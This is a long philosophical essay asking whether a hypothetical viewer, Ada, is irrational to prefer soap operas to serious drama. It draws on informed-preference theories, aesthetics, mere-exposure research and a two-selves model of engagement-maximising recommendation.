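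The researchers defined junk in two ways. Under the first definition, junk was short posts that had attracted a lot of attention, and the comparison material was longer posts that few people had shared or liked. Under the second, junk was posts with sensational or superficial content. Models trained on junk did worse on tests of reasoning and of finding information in long documents. They were also more likely to comply with harmful requests, and their answers to personality questionnaires suggested more narcissism and psychopathy. Under the first definition, as junk rose from none to all of the training text, scores fell from 74.9 to 57.2 on a set of school science questions and from 84.4 to 52.3 on a long-document task.

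The models' most common error was skipping steps in their reasoning. Further training on clean text and on examples of following instructions repaired some of the damage, but not all of it. It is unclear how far the result extends, because the models were small by current standards and all the junk came from one website. The popularity measure also does not account for the quality of a post, so some of the harm may come from the posts being short rather than from poor craft or false claims.

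Still, the experiment suggests an instrumental reason for some learners to avoid junk. If Ada is a machine that keeps training on everything she takes in, and she wants to keep solving hard problems, her evenings of soaps may weaken an ability she cares about much more than the soaps. In the two-option example, the rumour sheet beat the reliable source by 10 to 9, so any lasting damage that she counted as a loss of more than 1 would reverse the choice. But this reason doesn't apply if her developers don't train her on her leisure reading, because then reading the sheet won't make her reason any worse later.

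## Whether knowledge and reflection would remove the preference

Ada has watched part of one good drama, so her critics may suspect that she prefers the soaps only because she knows so little about the alternatives. Several philosophers have built an account of rational preference on this kind of suspicion. They compare an agent's preference with her informed preference, which is what she would want with full knowledge and clear reflection. This standard counts against Ada's preference only if an informed Ada would want something else, and a critic who relies on it needs grounds for predicting that she would.

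### Mill's competent judges

The best-known prediction of this kind was a response to Bentham's remark about push-pin, a children's game in which players flick pins at each other's pins and try to cross them. In *The Rationale of Reward*, he wrote that, prejudice apart, the game is "of equal value with the arts and sciences of music and poetry". He observed that everyone can play push-pin, while only a few people relish poetry, and he considered the game innocent but thought that poets deal in falsehoods. Most people know the remark from John Stuart Mill's misquotation, "quantity of pleasure being equal, push-pin is as good as poetry". Bentham counted the later effects of a pleasure as well as its intensity and length, so he could object to the soaps if they left Ada wretched the next morning. He would have no objection if, all things considered, they gave her more pleasure than the drama.

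Mill replied in the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861) that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. Gibbs explains in *Higher and Lower Pleasures* (1986) that Mill thinks only the feelings and judgement of experienced and competent people can measure either one. For Mill, one pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all of those who know both decidedly prefer it, and not out of a sense of duty. If they would also refuse to give it up for any amount of the other, even though it brings more discontent, Mill says its quality is so superior that quantity hardly matters.

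The refusal to trade at any quantity matters because low-quality pleasures are easy to get and plentiful. Roger Crisp illustrates this in the *Routledge Philosophy Guidebook to Mill on Utilitarianism* with a choice between the life of the composer Haydn, which is long, successful and full of music, and the life of an oyster, which contains only a faint pleasure but can last as long as you like. If Haydn's life contains a million units of pleasure and the oyster enjoys one unit a day, the oyster overtakes him after about 2,740 years. Mill can prefer Haydn's life however long the oyster lives, because he denies that the lower pleasure ever adds up to the higher one.

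Suppose almost everyone who knows both soaps and serious drama prefers the drama. This would be good evidence that the drama offers a pleasure worth having, and Ada would be unwise to ignore it. But it would not show that her preference is irrational. Mill requires only "almost all" of the judges to agree, so a few well-informed people may prefer the soaps without being mistaken about what they enjoy. The judges are also comparing kinds of pleasure, and in places Mill has whole ways of life in mind. Someone who would never give up drama for any number of soaps might still watch a soap after a long day.

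Mill knew that some people who have enjoyed the higher pleasures later abandon them. He thought they had usually lost the capacity for them because their work and company gave them no chance to exercise it, so they took up the only pleasures they could still get or enjoy. He doubted whether anyone who remained equally open to both kinds had ever "knowingly and calmly preferred the lower".

This explanation probably fits many people, but it can easily make the test worthless. If we disqualify every judge who chooses the soaps by assuming she has lost her capacity for better things, the remaining judges are bound to agree. We need to check capacity independently of the judge's final preference. We could ask whether she follows the drama, can tell its strong scenes from its weak ones, and enjoys it when she does watch. Ada seems to meet the first two conditions, but we don't know whether she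 would enjoy the drama, only that she tried it once and thought it well written.

### Running the test on Ada herself

Mill asks other people. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), asks instead what would happen to Ada's own desires if she confronted them with the facts. He calls the procedure "cognitive psychotherapy", and for Ada it would go roughly like this:

1. She collects the available facts that might affect her desire to watch soaps. These include how often the plots repeat, how she feels the morning after, and what the drama is like once a viewer knows the characters.
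2. She pictures these facts as vividly as she can. She does this repeatedly and at moments when they could make a difference, such as just before she turns on the television.
3. Nobody praises her, scolds her or calls the programmes trash, because Brandt wants the facts alone to affect her.
4. If the desire to watch survives, it is rational. If it disappears, it was irrational.

Brandt expected cognitive psychotherapy to be especially likely to remove some desires, such as those that rest on false beliefs or generalise from an untypical example. Perhaps Ada avoids serious drama because the only play she saw as a child was three hours long and she couldn't hear it. Cognitive psychotherapy might well remove that aversion. But her fondness for the soap characters rests on hundreds of evenings of enjoying their company, and she is unlikely to lose it by thinking about those evenings more clearly.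 Brandt accepts that a desire counts as rational if no information would remove it.

David Velleman objected that there is more than one way to present a fact vividly. A graph of Ada's lost sleep, a film about it and a friend's account of it could give her the same information but affect her desires differently. Losing a desire after vivid reflection also doesn't prove that the desire was irrational. Someone who pictured digestion at every meal might stop wanting to eat with friends, even though there was nothing wrong with wanting to.

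Peter Railton's procedure, in *Moral Realism* (1986), adds a second person. We imagine Ada-Plus, who knows everything about Ada's body, mind, history and circumstances, and reasons without error. Then we ask what she would want Ada to want if she were about to take Ada's place. Railton's example is Lonnie, who feels ill and homesick in a foreign country and longs for milk because it reminds him of home. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. Lonnie-Plus does, and would want him to want clear fluids. The soaps comfort Ada much as milk comforts Lonnie. If they are ruining her sleep, Ada-Plus would probably tell her to choose a different comfort.

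Ada-Plus is choosing for Ada, not for herself. Ada-Plus knows how every episode ends, so they would all bore her, and the plot of the drama would bore her for the same reason. Some people who expect a brilliant mind to tire of trash may be imagining a mind like hers. But Ada doesn't know how tonight's episode ends, and Ada-Plus can see that Ada will enjoy finding out. Railton's theory is about what is good for a person, so it applies most directly to content that is low-quality because it brings no lasting benefit. It doesn't imply that Ada must find the drama's better writing more attractive.

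Brandt and Railton both let different people have different informed preferences, but Michael Smith does not. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argues that Ada has reason to do what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. To become fully rational, she would correct her false beliefs, add the relevant true ones, and try to make her desires coherent by looking for general desires that explain and justify her particular ones and giving up those that don't fit. Smith claims that everyone who completed this process would want the same things done in the same circumstances. He thinks we assume this when we argue about reasons, since otherwise Ada and her colleague would merely be describing different things, her reasons and his. Smith concludes that if fully rational people would not converge on the same desires, there are no reasons of this kind.

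Smith doesn't claim to have proved that fully rational people would converge. He points out that argument has already brought people closer together on some moral questions, and he hopes this will continue. His claim also counts less against Ada than it seems to, because he treats some tastes as part of a person's circumstances. If you like wine and your friend likes beer, a wine bar around the corner gives you a reason to go there but gives your friend none. Everyone can agree on this, including people who dislike both drinks. Fully rational people could likewise agree that someone who loves soaps and has a free evening should watch one. Smith's procedure would count against Ada only if they agreed that she should get rid of the taste, and Smith gives no particular reason to expect that.

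### The man who counts grass

John Rawls offers a better reason for expecting an informed Ada to change her preference. His Aristotelian Principle, from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), is that, other things being equal, people enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more as they develop an ability further or use it in more complex ways. For example, people who play both chess and draughts well usually prefer chess. If this is right, Ada should enjoy a drama in which she has to keep track of six characters' motives more than a soap in which ominous music identifies the villain.

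Rawls regards the principle as a tendency that other things can outweigh. Learning is tiring, and at some point the extra enjoyment no longer justifies the effort of getting better at something. Ada also uses very complex abilities all day, and the principle does not require her to keep using them after dinner. The principle is also a claim about human psychology, so it gives no reason to expect the same tendency in a machine.

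Rawls does not think that a person's good depends on the principle. He imagines an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns, and who supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee. Rawls admits that we would look for a hidden explanation, such as a neurotic fear of other people. But if the man's nature is to enjoy this and nothing else, and there is no feasible way to change him, then Rawls concludes that counting grass is his good. This is because Rawls defines a person's good by the plan of life they would choose after careful deliberation with full knowledge of the relevant facts, and any sensible plan for this man would centre on counting grass.

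Ada resembles the grass counter, except that he can't enjoy anything else and she may be able to. If she could learn to love the drama with little effort, her best plan might include doing so. Rawls's concession applies fully to her only if she can enjoy nothing but the soaps, or if the alternatives would take more effort than they are worth to her. Whether either condition holds depends on her psychology, and nobody can settle it by thinking about what intelligence is.

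### Why care what the critics enjoy?

Ada could try to find out by consulting people with better taste, whom Hume described in his essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* closely connects his views on art to his theories of thought and emotion. He held that beauty is a matter of feeling, just as he held that reason cannot oppose a passion, but he still thought that some people's feelings are a better guide than others'. His true judges have good sense and a delicate sensibility, are free from prejudice, and have practised judging and comparing many works. Hume took their joint verdict to be the standard of taste.

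To illustrate delicacy, Hume borrows a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who taste the same cask of wine. Both like it, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. The bystanders had drunk the same wine without noticing either taste. Hume thinks comparison matters for a similar reason. Even a vulgar ballad has some harmony, and only a person who knows better poetry will find it harsh. He would presumably expect Ada to hear the dialogue in her soaps differently after a year of good plays.

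Levinson based his ideal critics on these judges, but in *Hume's Standard of Taste: The Real Problem* (2002) he thinks this leaves out the most important question, which is why someone who is not an ideal critic should care what ideal critics enjoy. Ada already enjoys many programmes, so why should she exchange them for others that please people unlike her?

Levinson starts from masterpieces, works that have gone on pleasing people in different periods and cultures. Their survival suggests that they have an unusual capacity to reward those who understand them. Ideal critics appreciate such works fully, so their preferences among other works are a good sign of which ones have the same capacity. Ada therefore has reason to believe that following their advice and developing her taste would give her more rewarding experiences. mjzenz's *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste*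 takes this further and treats a standard of taste as a way of predicting which works will please us most.

If it is a prediction, Ada can ask how much she would gain and how long it would take. Suppose a soap gives her 5 units of enjoyment an evening and the drama gives her 3, but after 200 evenings of practice the drama would give her 8. Over T evenings, the soaps yield 5T. Switching to drama yields 3 × 200 + 8(T − 200) = 8T − 1,000, which is greater once T is more than about 333. If she watched every evening, she would be ahead within a year, so if she wanted only enjoyment, she would be foolish not to switch. But if practice raised the drama to just 5.5, she would need 1,000 evenings to break even, and she might reasonably not bother.

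Levinson's answer therefore gives some viewers an instrumental reason to change. Ada has this reason only if she wants more rewarding experiences and is enough like the critics for their verdict to predict hers. If she wants these particular programmes for their own sake, she can accept everything Levinson says about masterpieces and keep watching.

### Whether anyone could be fully informed

All these tests rely on someone who knows what both options are like. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel doubts that one person could know what all the lives open to her are like. Knowing what a life is like often requires living it, and living one life can make it impossible to know what another is like. Someone who has seen the world can't experience the life of an Amish farmer who has never known of other ways to live.

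A defender might suggest that the idealised person could live one life, forget it, live the next, and recover all her memories at the end. Sobel replies that we have no reason to trust the judgement of someone who has suddenly remembered many incompatible lives. Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), adds that a person's temperament and concerns always affect how she responds to facts. Ada-Plus will therefore never properly appreciate some lives if she keeps Ada's temperament, but if she loses it, Ada may wonder why this stranger's wishes should count for her.

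The same difficulty affects television on a smaller scale. Part of the pleasure of a soap may depend on not noticing how clumsy the dialogue is. Once Ada has trained her ear on good drama, she may never again be able to watch a soap as she does now. Mill would then call her a competent judge just when she had lost access to one of the two pleasures. If the trained Ada reports that soaps are tedious, she is truthfully describing how they seem to her after the training, but the present Ada is asking about soaps as she experiences them before it.

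This objection seems weaker against ordinary comparisons than against the claim that there is one fully informed preference over whole lives, because people remember what they used to enjoy. A man who has given up sugar in his tea can usually say whether he likes tea more than he did before, though his memory may be biased in favour of his present habits. Railton could also say that Ada-Plus doesn't have to share Ada's experiences, because she knows exactly how Ada would react to each programme. But to give advice, she would still have to decide which of Ada's reactions matter most. If she counts only the amount of enjoyment, that measure settles the question and her informed preference is unnecessary.

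### The coherent anorexic

Even if full information is possible, reflection might not make a person's preferences sensible. Allan Gibbard, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), describes an ideally coherent anorexic, who would rather starve to death than have a figure plump enough to sustain life. Actual anorexia can involve false beliefs about one's body, and starvation affects a person's thinking, so Brandt or Railton could criticise the preferences of many real sufferers. Gibbard's character has no such errors. She knows what starving is like and what she is giving up, and her preferences are consistent, but she still wants to be thin above all.

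Most people feel certain that something is wrong with this preference, but a theory that requires only knowledge and coherence can't call it irrational. Smith can say that she isn't fully rational, because fully rational people would converge on wanting to live. But he then has to explain what would change her mind. She already knows any fact that might do so, and the example rules out a conflict among her desires. He might say that her desires would be better justified if they fitted the general desires other people have, but she will ask why she should revise her desires instead of the others revising theirs.

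Gibbard himself concludes instead that when we call a choice rational, we express acceptance of norms that permit it. On his view, someone who calls the anorexic irrational is rejecting the norms she lives by rather than predicting what she would want after reflection.

People tend to be much more tolerant of Rawls's grass counter than of Gibbard's anorexic. Both are fully informed and coherent, and the obvious difference is that she dies. If we call her irrational for that reason, we are judging her preference by its content, and being informed is not enough to make a preference rational. But Ada is far closer to the grass counter, so someone who thinks rationality forbids starving oneself for a thinner figure may still think it permits a preference for soap operas.

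### What repeated viewing does to taste

Mill and Hume both assume that when experienced people prefer better works, it is because experience has taught them something about those works. Psychologists have another explanation, the mere exposure effect, which is the tendency to like something more after encountering it repeatedly, even without remembering the encounters. If this explained taste completely, a critic's love of Monet and Ada's love of soap operas would both be products of repeated exposure, and the critic's experience would give his verdict no authority.

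Cutting (2003) tested for the effect in people's preferences among Impressionist paintings. He paired 66 pictures from one collection with others by the same artists, similar in style and subject, and then searched Cornell University's libraries for reproductions, finding 4,232 in 980 books. Adults generally preferred the picture in each pair that had been reproduced more often, even though the students in the first study recognised fewer than 3% of the images. Children aged six to nine chose the more reproduced picture only 51% of the time, presumably because they had not yet seen much Impressionist art.

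Cutting then tried to change students' preferences by showing them some of the pictures at the start of 21 lectures, for about two seconds each and without comment. Over the course, they saw the less published picture from each of 51 pairs four times and the more published one once. When 116 students later chose between them, they picked the more published picture 48% of the time, compared with 57% in an earlier class that had not seen the slides. Cutting argues that if students had been judging only quality, the slides would have made no difference, though he grants that quality could still play some part. The difference of nine percentage points between two different classes shows that familiarity affects taste, but other influences could still matter a lot.

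All of these paintings were by accomplished artists, so the results don't show whether familiarity would also help bad work. *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (Meskin, Phelan and colleagues, 2013) tested this with paintings by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian artist, and Thomas Kinkade, an American whose pictures many critics consider kitsch. According to the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, over 100 students took part. Students who had already seen pictures once or several times, and a control group who had not, rated how much they liked every painting. Exposure made people like the Kinkades less. The university says it made them like the Millais paintings more, but *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (Meskin, Moore and colleagues, 2013) says only that liking for the Millais paintings did not drop.

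This result supports the premise that experience reveals something about quality, since familiarity alone should have made students like Kinkade more too. The support is only modest, however, because nobody can generalise from one bad artist to all bad art, as Cutting points out in *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, a later reply to Bence Nanay. He says a proper test would need at least two bad artists and two good ones, all from the same period. With Kinkade as the only bad artist, students might have tired of his style for reasons unrelated to its quality. Cutting nevertheless accepts that exposure may work differently for good and bad art.

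*Mere Exposure Leads to Less Liking for Negative Stimuli*, a 2019 conference poster by Pestonji-Dixon, Graf and Tran, reports a similar decline in liking for negative images that people saw too briefly to notice. It doesn't replicate the Kinkade result, though. Meskin and colleagues argue that their paintings were not "negative" in the sense psychologists usually intend, and a picture of a cosy cottage may be bad art without being unpleasant to look at.

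From their findings, Meskin and colleagues suggest a rough test: a work is probably bad if people like it less after seeing it repeatedly, and probably good if they like it more. They say they considered using the painter Armen Eloyan as an example of bad art in a further experiment, but dropped him when they began to like his pictures more. Dropping him makes sense if the test is reliable, but an experiment can't show that bad art loses its appeal if the researchers first remove any bad art that doesn't. By the same test, Ada's soaps would count as good, since she has watched hundreds of episodes and still likes them.

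It is also unclear how far these experiments apply to Ada. Nanay, in *Perceptual learning, the mere exposure effect and aesthetic antirealism*, notes that Cutting's students usually answered in less than a second, while the philosopher Richard Wollheim spent an average of two hours in front of a painting before judging it. A quick reaction is poor evidence of what someone would prefer after the careful reflection that Brandt describes. Nanay also points out that the students had already seen the pictures they judged. Ada watches a new episode each evening, so her case depends on whether seeing many things of one kind makes people like new examples of it. Cutting cites an experiment with Chinese characters and polygons that found such an effect, though it was smaller than for the repeated items themselves. If the same is true of television, Ada's habit may be strengthening her taste.

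### Well-educated people who watch bad films

Mill claims that nobody who can enjoy both kinds of pleasure calmly prefers the lower. We can also check this more directly by looking for people who know good work well and choose bad work anyway. Keyvan Sarkhosh and Winfried Menninghaus found some in *Enjoying Trash Films* (2016), an online survey of people who regularly watch films they themselves call trash. The Inquirer's *Intellectuals enjoy ‘trash’ films, study finds* (2016) reports that the survey had 372 respondents, who were active on Facebook and in trash-film forums.

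The Max Planck Society's *For the love of trash films* (2016) describes a group of trash film fans. Almost 90% were men. They had above-average education and also strongly liked art cinema. Most agreed that "cheap" was the best word for trash films, and the titles they mentioned most often were *Sharknado*, *Plan 9 from Outer Space* and *The Toxic Avenger*. They found such films amusing and generally watched them with irony. Many also wrote about them in forums and blogs.

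The survey can't show that people with terrible taste in films tend to be smarter, as the *Inquirer* article claims, because education isn't the same as intelligence and people who discuss trash films online may differ from other viewers of those films. But it does show that some people know and enjoy good films and still seek out bad ones. This counts against the prediction that knowledge of better work will remove a taste for worse. It is weaker evidence against Mill, because he was talking about which pleasure people would keep if they had to give one up, and many of these viewers might give up *Sharknado* before art cinema.

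Trash-film fans are also an imperfect model for Ada because they watch ironically, while she watches her soaps sincerely. A fan who laughs at a badly made shark is enjoying how poor the film is, and may be drawing on a detailed knowledge of cinema. This fits Rawls's principle quite well, since even a crude film can give a knowledgeable viewer something complex to do. Knowledge may even have created the preference for some of these viewers, because they need to know how a shark attack usually looks on screen to find a badly made one funny.

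## When an agent rejects its own taste

Suppose that Ada, unlike the trash-film fans, is no longer at peace with her taste. She still prefers the soaps to the drama every evening, but she now wishes she didn't. She seems to agree with her critics, but whether she is irrational depends on what she objects to in herself and what she does about it.

### Wanting to want something else

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of such wishes in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Sider defines the terms in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as watch tonight's episode. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. Someone has a second-order volition if she wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act.

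Frankfurt illustrates the difference with a doctor who treats drug addicts. The doctor might want to feel their craving, to understand them better, without wanting it to make him take the drug. A television scholar might similarly want to feel a desire for soaps but still want to watch the drama instead. Ada wants her desire for soaps to stop determining what she watches in the evening, so she has a second-order volition.

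An unwilling addict, in Frankfurt's sense, wants to act on his desire to stay off the drug, but he acts on his craving instead. A willing addict is glad of his craving. Frankfurt also describes the "wanton", who has no second-order volitions. A wanton may be torn between the drug and something else, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on. Frankfurt counts animals and young children as wantons, but a wanton can still reason superbly about how to get what he wants.

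Intelligence alone doesn't ensure that an agent will criticise its own tastes until only the good ones are left, though some people expect it to. Ada could be brilliant and still be a wanton about television, not caring which of her desires about it she acts on. Frankfurt (2005) later traced self-criticism to the ability to step back from one's own stream of consciousness and monitor it, which he considers more primitive than the capacity for reason.

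Frankfurt says the unwilling addict lacks free will, not that he is irrational. Scanlon describes the condition as an internal unfreedom that is bad from the addict's own point of view. We need to know more about Ada's complaint to tell whether she is also irrational.

### Weakness, conflict and guilt

Suppose Ada judges that, all things considered, she ought to go to bed. She could turn off the television, but she starts another episode. This is weakness of will, or akrasia, which makes her irrational by her own standards.

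Some similar evenings don't involve weakness. If Ada decides at eleven that another episode is worth being tired in the morning, she has changed her mind. She may regret it at breakfast, but she hasn't acted against her judgement. And if she could not turn the television off, whatever she decided, it seems wrong to criticise her for watching, because she had no choice. Most real evenings probably fall somewhere between these two, so it is hard to say how often people are weak.

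Alternatively, Ada may have a lasting conflict between two rankings. She ranks the soaps above the drama as a way to spend the evening, but she ranks wanting the drama above wanting the soaps. These rankings don't contradict each other, because one compares programmes and the other compares desires. Conditions such as transitivity apply within a single ranking, so they don't rule out the conflict. Someone with hay fever may likewise want to rub her eyes and wish she didn't want to.

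Ada could try to resolve the conflict by losing her taste for soaps, but *It's Easy Being Free* points out that an agent in her position could change her second-order attitude instead. That might be wise if Ada had picked up her wish not to like soaps from snobbish colleagues and it had never done her any good. The wish doesn't have authority over her other desires just because it is about them. She could even wish that she didn't mind liking soaps. As Scanlon notes, Frankfurt later asked how a person's higher-order attitudes relate to one another.

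Much depends on how strongly Ada holds each attitude and how hard it would be to change. If she intends to change her taste and believes that only watching a month of drama will change it, she is means-end incoherent unless she also intends to watch the drama. But if the month would be more of a burden than she thinks the new taste is worth, she can keep wishing for that taste, just as someone can wish she spoke French and sensibly never take a lesson.

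A guilty pleasure need not involve either problem. Ada may feel bad about the soaps because they lack the originality and rigour she demands of her own work, even though she is sure her evenings shouldn't have to meet that standard. She then has no judgement against watching and no settled wish to lose the taste, so nothing is wrong with her preference, though her guilt needs explaining.

### What people feel guilty about

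In *An empirical investigation of guilty pleasures*, Goffin and Cova (2019) tentatively concluded from three studies of people's own guilty pleasures that the guilt has more to do with personal norms and social expectations than with aesthetic norms. They already had reason to doubt that the guilt comes from thinking one ought to enjoy good art, because earlier research suggested that most people deny that there are aesthetic norms. Guilt about soaps is therefore poor evidence that Ada regards their bad writing as a reason not to watch.

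But personal norms may well apply to leisure. If Ada thinks, "I don't want to be someone who spends her evenings like this", and means it, she has the conflict between rankings described above, and perhaps a weak will too. Social expectations better explain the harmless kind of guilty pleasure, because a person can be embarrassed by what others would think without agreeing with them.

In *How Should I Feel About This?*, Togans and McConnell (2025) asked 559 people to name a guilty pleasure. The participants were two groups of undergraduates and an older group recruited online. Food was the most common answer (165), followed by television, films and online video (157) and then music (53). The examples in the instructions included food and television, which may have raised those two counts.

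In the older group, amusement and contentment each averaged about 5.2 on a nine-point scale, while guilt averaged 4.6 and embarrassment 4.1. On a seven-point scale, people rated their likelihood of indulging at 6.1 when alone, 5.1 with a close friend and only 2.9 with a stranger, which suggests that an audience matters a good deal. Among the undergraduates in the second study, those who felt more embarrassed were less willing to indulge in front of every kind of audience, but no less willing to do so alone.

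The older group also rated their reasons for indulging. Relieving stress scored highest, at 4.7 out of 7, while a planned reward scored 4.1 and an uncontrollable habit 3.3. People may prefer to describe a habit as a reward, so these answers may not be entirely accurate. Still, they aren't evidence that a guilty pleasure usually involves a loss of control.

Some philosophers think that much of this guilt is a mistake. Cooke (2019), in *'Guilty' pleasures are often worthwhile pleasures*, argues that many so-called guilty pleasures can contribute to a good life because they give pleasure and don't merit guilt. *Should we feel guilty pleasure?* compares theories that connect the guilt with the self, with society and with morality, and concludes that only the moral theory gives good reasons to think the guilt is justified. That seems too strict. If Ada has resolved to spend her evenings on music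 and has let another week go by without doing so, she may reasonably feel bad even though she has wronged nobody else.

### A model with two selves

Ada's choices look the same to an observer whether or not she approves of them. This is a problem for any company that chooses what to show her based on what she has watched. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have wanted someone to take the bowl away.

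Their model divides a user into an impulsive self, which they call "system 1", and a reflective, forward-looking self, "system 2". The user receives a series of items, which for Ada are episodes. Four quantities determine what happens:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is what the reflective self would gain by spending the same time on something else.
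- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. It measures what Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's "span".
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. They call this "moreishness".

The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. Once it has had enough, Ada can leave only when an item fails to hook her, so she watches another p/(1 − p) items on average. She gains nothing from these and loses W on each. Her expected viewing time, counted in items, is therefore

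E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

and her expected net utility is

E[S] = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the second formula gives a negative number, the reflective self foresees this and never turns on the television, so both quantities are zero.

Suppose that v̄ = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.75. Ada then wants four episodes an evening, and each of those gives her 1 more than she would get from doing something else. The company can make its soaps more moreish, say by ending every episode on a cliffhanger and starting the next one automatically:

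| Moreishness p | Episodes watched | Unwanted episodes | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As p rises from 0 to 0.8, Ada's viewing time doubles and her net utility from watching falls to zero. Above 0.8 she gives up the soaps, so the company sees its figures improve steadily until it loses her as a viewer. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the value that maximises viewing time always leaves the user with a net utility of zero. This holds even if the company cares only about its users' happiness but measures it by time spent.

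But making the content more moreish can leave her better off. Suppose the cliffhangers also make the episodes more enjoyable to the reflective self, so that v̄ = 2 + p. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 then increases her viewing from 4 episodes to 5 and her utility from 4 to 5. Her utility falls as p rises further, reaching zero at about p = 0.88, when she watches between 11 and 12 episodes.

Viewing time can also rise while utility falls, without any loss of control. Suppose the writers stretch a short story over many episodes, so that q rises to 0.9 and v̄ falls to 1.3, while p stays at zero. Ada watches ten episodes instead of four, and her utility drops from 4 to 3. She wants to watch every one of them, but she would have been better off with the shorter version.

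Kleinberg and colleagues show that the content that maximises time spent can give less utility than other available content only if it is more moreish, or if it has a longer span and a lower value per item. If nothing on offer is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, maximising time does little harm. They suggest that the most watched calculus tutorial might be the best one, while clickbait can attract many views and have little value.

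The most questionable step is treating the reflective self's preferences as the user's actual preferences. The impulsive self enjoys the unwanted episodes, but E[S] excludes this enjoyment. If it were worth as much to Ada as whatever else she could have done, the extra episodes would leave her no worse off. Siding with the reflective self seems right when she is up at three in the morning, tired and annoyed, but less obviously so when the reflective self is repeating her colleagues' opinion of soap operas.

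### One self with a plan

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, assume a single self when they explain heavy consumption. They propose that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ much between people. They compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which we don't argue about because they will be there next year and are the same for everyone. When two people behave differently, they say, economists should look for differences in the prices those people face or in their incomes.

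On this account people don't enjoy programmes directly. They produce enjoyment from programmes, time and skill, and much of the skill comes from earlier consumption. Stigler and Becker call it "consumption capital". Someone who has heard a lot of good music gets more out of an hour of it, so her appreciation costs her less. The price of a unit of enjoyment is

w/MP − A,

where w is the value of an hour, MP is the enjoyment that another hour would produce, and A is the value of the time she will save later because she has added to her skill now. Stigler and Becker call such a habit a beneficial addiction. In a harmful addiction, consumption uses up the capital, and A is a later cost that the person has to add to w/MP.

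Ada and her critics could therefore have the same tastes but different experience. The critics have spent years learning to enjoy drama, while she has spent years getting to know the characters in her soaps. Stigler and Becker slyly define good music as music that educated people like.

A harmful addiction can make someone consume more while enjoying it less. Suppose each episode used to give Ada 5 units of comfort, and she watched four a week for a total of 20. After years of the same plots, an episode gives her only 2.5. Each unit of comfort now takes twice as much time, so she settles for 15 a week, which takes six episodes. She watches 50% more and gets 25% less comfort, although her tastes haven't changed and she has made no mistake.

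Stigler and Becker apply the same reasoning to heroin. They claim that if a user accurately foresees the effects and takes it anyway, she is better off than if someone prevented her, and would be better off still if a new drug reduced the damage. They call heroin harmful only in the sense that using it reduces her capital, not that she is unwise to use it. Becker and Kevin Murphy developed the idea in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), in which past consumption affects how a person fares both when she consumes and when she abstains. The engagement model leaves out this effect of past consumption, so moreishness captures only part of addiction.

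A planner can also have a wish like Ada's. She can wish that the soaps stayed enjoyable, or that she could enjoy the drama without months of practice, and still think she chose correctly given how things are.

Stigler and Becker admit that nobody can prove their thesis directly, and they reasonably ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. But the thesis has the same weakness as a coherence condition that lets us describe outcomes as finely as we like. If we may assume a new kind of capital whenever someone's behaviour changes, we can make almost any habit look planned.

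### Telling the two accounts apart

We can't tell from Ada's viewing record which account is right. Heavy viewing and viewing that grows over the years are compatible with both. So is sudden abstinence, because the reflective self may avoid a programme that it couldn't stop watching, and a planner may avoid a harmful good whose effects she foresees. Her response to prices doesn't help much either. Stigler and Becker expect a price rise to reduce a beneficial addiction a lot and a harmful one only a little. This distinguishes a planner with a beneficial addiction from one with a harmful addiction, but an impulsive viewer might also ignore the price.

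Better evidence would come from offering Ada a way to restrain herself. When p is 0.75 in the example, a timer that made her stop and think after every episode would raise her utility from 1 to 4, so she should be willing to give up as much as 3 units of utility to have it. A planner should give up nothing for it, since she already stops when she means to. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest looking at how viewers respond to an on-screen prompt to take a break. Those who still want to watch will carry on, while those who were only hooked will tend to leave.

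The company could also ask Ada how much she meant to watch. If she meant to watch four episodes and usually watches seven, the overrun of three gives p/(1 − p) = 3, so p = 0.75. Her answer may be unreliable, because people who are embarrassed about a habit may understate how much of it they intended. Asking separately how satisfied she was with each evening would help. In the model, beyond a certain session length, satisfaction falls with length if p is greater than q and rises if q is greater than p.

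A more direct test is to take the content away and see whether people are worse off, as Stigler and Becker's planner should be if she is right about her own interests. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments by Tromholt (2016) and by Allcott and colleagues (2022) in which people who gave up social media did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier. These results count against the planning account for at least some users. But happiness during an experiment isn't the same as utility over a lifetime, and the results may not apply to soap operas.

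### When the mistake is Ada's own

Regret alone doesn't show that Ada was irrational to turn on the television. When p is 0.5, she can expect to watch one episode too many, and she will probably wish afterwards that she had stopped sooner. But the evening as a whole is still worth 3 to her reflective self. She acts irrationally only if she keeps watching against her judgement when she could have stopped.

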